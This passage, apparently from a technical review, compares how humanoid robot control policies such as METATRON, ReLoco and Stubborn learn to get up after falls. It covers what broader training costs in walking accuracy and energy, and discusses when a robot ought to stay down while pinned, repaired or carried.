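*METATRON* (Tessler, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one network for many tasks, but separate software decides when the robot should get up. The network receives a partial description of what the robot should do, such as a walking velocity or a position for one hand. When the torso of a G1 drops below 65 per cent of its standing height, the software replaces the current goal with the goal of raising the torso. It restores the original goal once the torso is above 90 per cent.

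Four teacher policies first learn different collections of movements with reinforcement learning, and the final network learns to copy their actions. One teacher specialises in getting up, and its examples carry a tenth of the training weight. Its recordings come from another simulated policy, which produced five-second get-up movements from random poses on the ground.

This design still needs a detector, but it doesn't hand control to a different network. The same network can practise and learn the transition from the stand-up goal to a walking goal. On hardware, the robot got up from its front, its back and a sitting position. Tessler and colleagues say further trials would be needed to measure how reliably it does this.

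### What broader training costs

Time on the ground takes up less of the data as the policy improves. Suppose half of all 20-second episodes start with the robot on the ground. A robot that cannot yet get up spends all of those episodes there, so half of the data comes from the ground. Once it can get up in 2 seconds, that share falls to 5 per cent. Any loss of walking practice is therefore greatest early in training, so adding fallen starts could slow learning without making the finished policy less accurate.

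KungfuAthleteBot fits this pattern. Lei and colleagues compared the complete method with a version trained only to track the motion, using a five-minute Tai Chi sequence. The tracking errors were similar, but the complete method needed about 16,000 training iterations, compared with 2,500 for the tracking-only version. Tai Chi is slow, so the result may not hold for flips or fast kicks, where a small loss of accuracy can cause a fall.

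In another matched comparison, Tessler and colleagues trained a version of METATRON without recovery data, keeping the amount of training and the network size the same. Both versions then had to walk to a target, with and without pushes from the simulator. Without pushes, the version trained without recovery data reached the target in 92 per cent of 500 attempts, and the full version did better. The full version also did better at every level of force, although at 400 newtons the success rates were 33.0 and 31.8 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding recovery data evidently did not make the robot worse at reaching a target. The test did not measure how accurately it followed a velocity command.

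In ReLoco, the full method had a walking speed error of 0.127 metres per second, compared with 0.072 for the version without a style reward. Both versions trained for recovery, so the difference could come from the style reward, which takes half of the weight away from the task rewards. The robot did not learn to get up without that reward, so in this set-up learning to get up meant walking less accurately. Training a version only to walk, with the same style reward, would show whether fallen starts also make walking less accurate.

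Stubborn followed a large collection of motions more closely than a tracking baseline, with an average body position error of 49 millimetres compared with the baseline's 63. The two methods differ in several ways, including how they choose starting frames, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from practising recovery. The result does show that a policy can recover from falls and still track accurately.

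There is less evidence on energy use. Fu and colleagues measured only the energy needed to get up, so their results do not show whether a policy that can get up uses more energy when it walks. From random fallen poses, ReLoco used 3.1 kilojoules and took 2.0 seconds, while HoST used 10.7 kilojoules and took 1.6 seconds. HoST succeeded slightly more often, 99.9 per cent of the time compared with 98.3 per cent for ReLoco.

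### When a robot should stay down

Most of these rewards encourage the robot to raise its body whenever it is low. But sometimes the robot should stay where it is, for example while someone repairs it, holds it down or frees a trapped hand. Starting episodes from fallen poses does not by itself teach the robot to recognise those situations.

ReLoco's policy has no command for lying still. It receives a velocity command, but in the get-up tests the robot stood up with that command set to zero. An operator who sets the speed to zero to keep a fallen robot still could therefore make it stand up.

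A policy that follows recordings, as in Stubborn, KungfuAthleteBot and *Embrace Collisions*, is more flexible because the recording can include low postures. But when the recording shows someone standing, a person holding the robot down creates the same error as a fall.

ReLoco, Stubborn, KungfuAthleteBot and METATRON don't test what a unified policy does when something pins the robot, so this can only be inferred. Suppose four joints in ReLoco each push with 200 newton-metres. The torque penalty, which is the sum of the squared torques multiplied by one millionth, is then 0.16 points per step. Raising the torso from 0.2 to 0.9 metres increases the height reward from 0.01 to 0.59, and the robot can then also earn the rewards for walking. In training, a brief effort therefore usually gained more reward than it lost in penalties. If a person or a shelf holds the torso down after training has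 ended, the effort brings no reward, but the policy can no longer learn from this.

The policy's inputs also make a failed attempt hard to recognise. ReLoco's network receives only the current readings and its previous output. UniReLo's inputs cover five control steps, or a tenth of a second. Neither set of inputs directly shows whether the robot has been pushing for half a second or for ten seconds, so either policy may keep repeating the start of a get-up movement.

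Tests on a dedicated get-up policy make this more plausible. Before Lu and colleagues added a penalty for stalled joints, some robots under obstacles kept pushing hard for nearly the whole trial. Their work doesn't cover people holding the robot, and a policy that also walks could behave differently.

Learning to get up could also affect what happens when someone carries the robot. METATRON measures torso height relative to the lowest part of the body. If two people carry a G1 horizontally, its torso is close to that point, and the software would probably command a standing height even though the robot is in the air. For the other policies, the gravity reading is the same as when the robot is lying on the floor, so their training could make a carried robot more active than it would be under a walking policy.

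METATRON already has exceptions for some low postures. During remote-controlled crouching, the software lowers the recovery threshold to match the height the operator requests. It also turns off automatic recovery while the robot follows a detailed recording. A developer could add a similar exception for carrying or repairs, because the stand-up request comes from ordinary code outside the network.

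For a policy without such a request, the developer would need to add a stay-down command and train the robot to obey it. In some episodes, the developer could hold the body in place and reward low torque, much as HAFO rewards still legs while a rope pulls on the robot. The robot needs the command because its joint readings may not show whether a shelf or a person is holding it.
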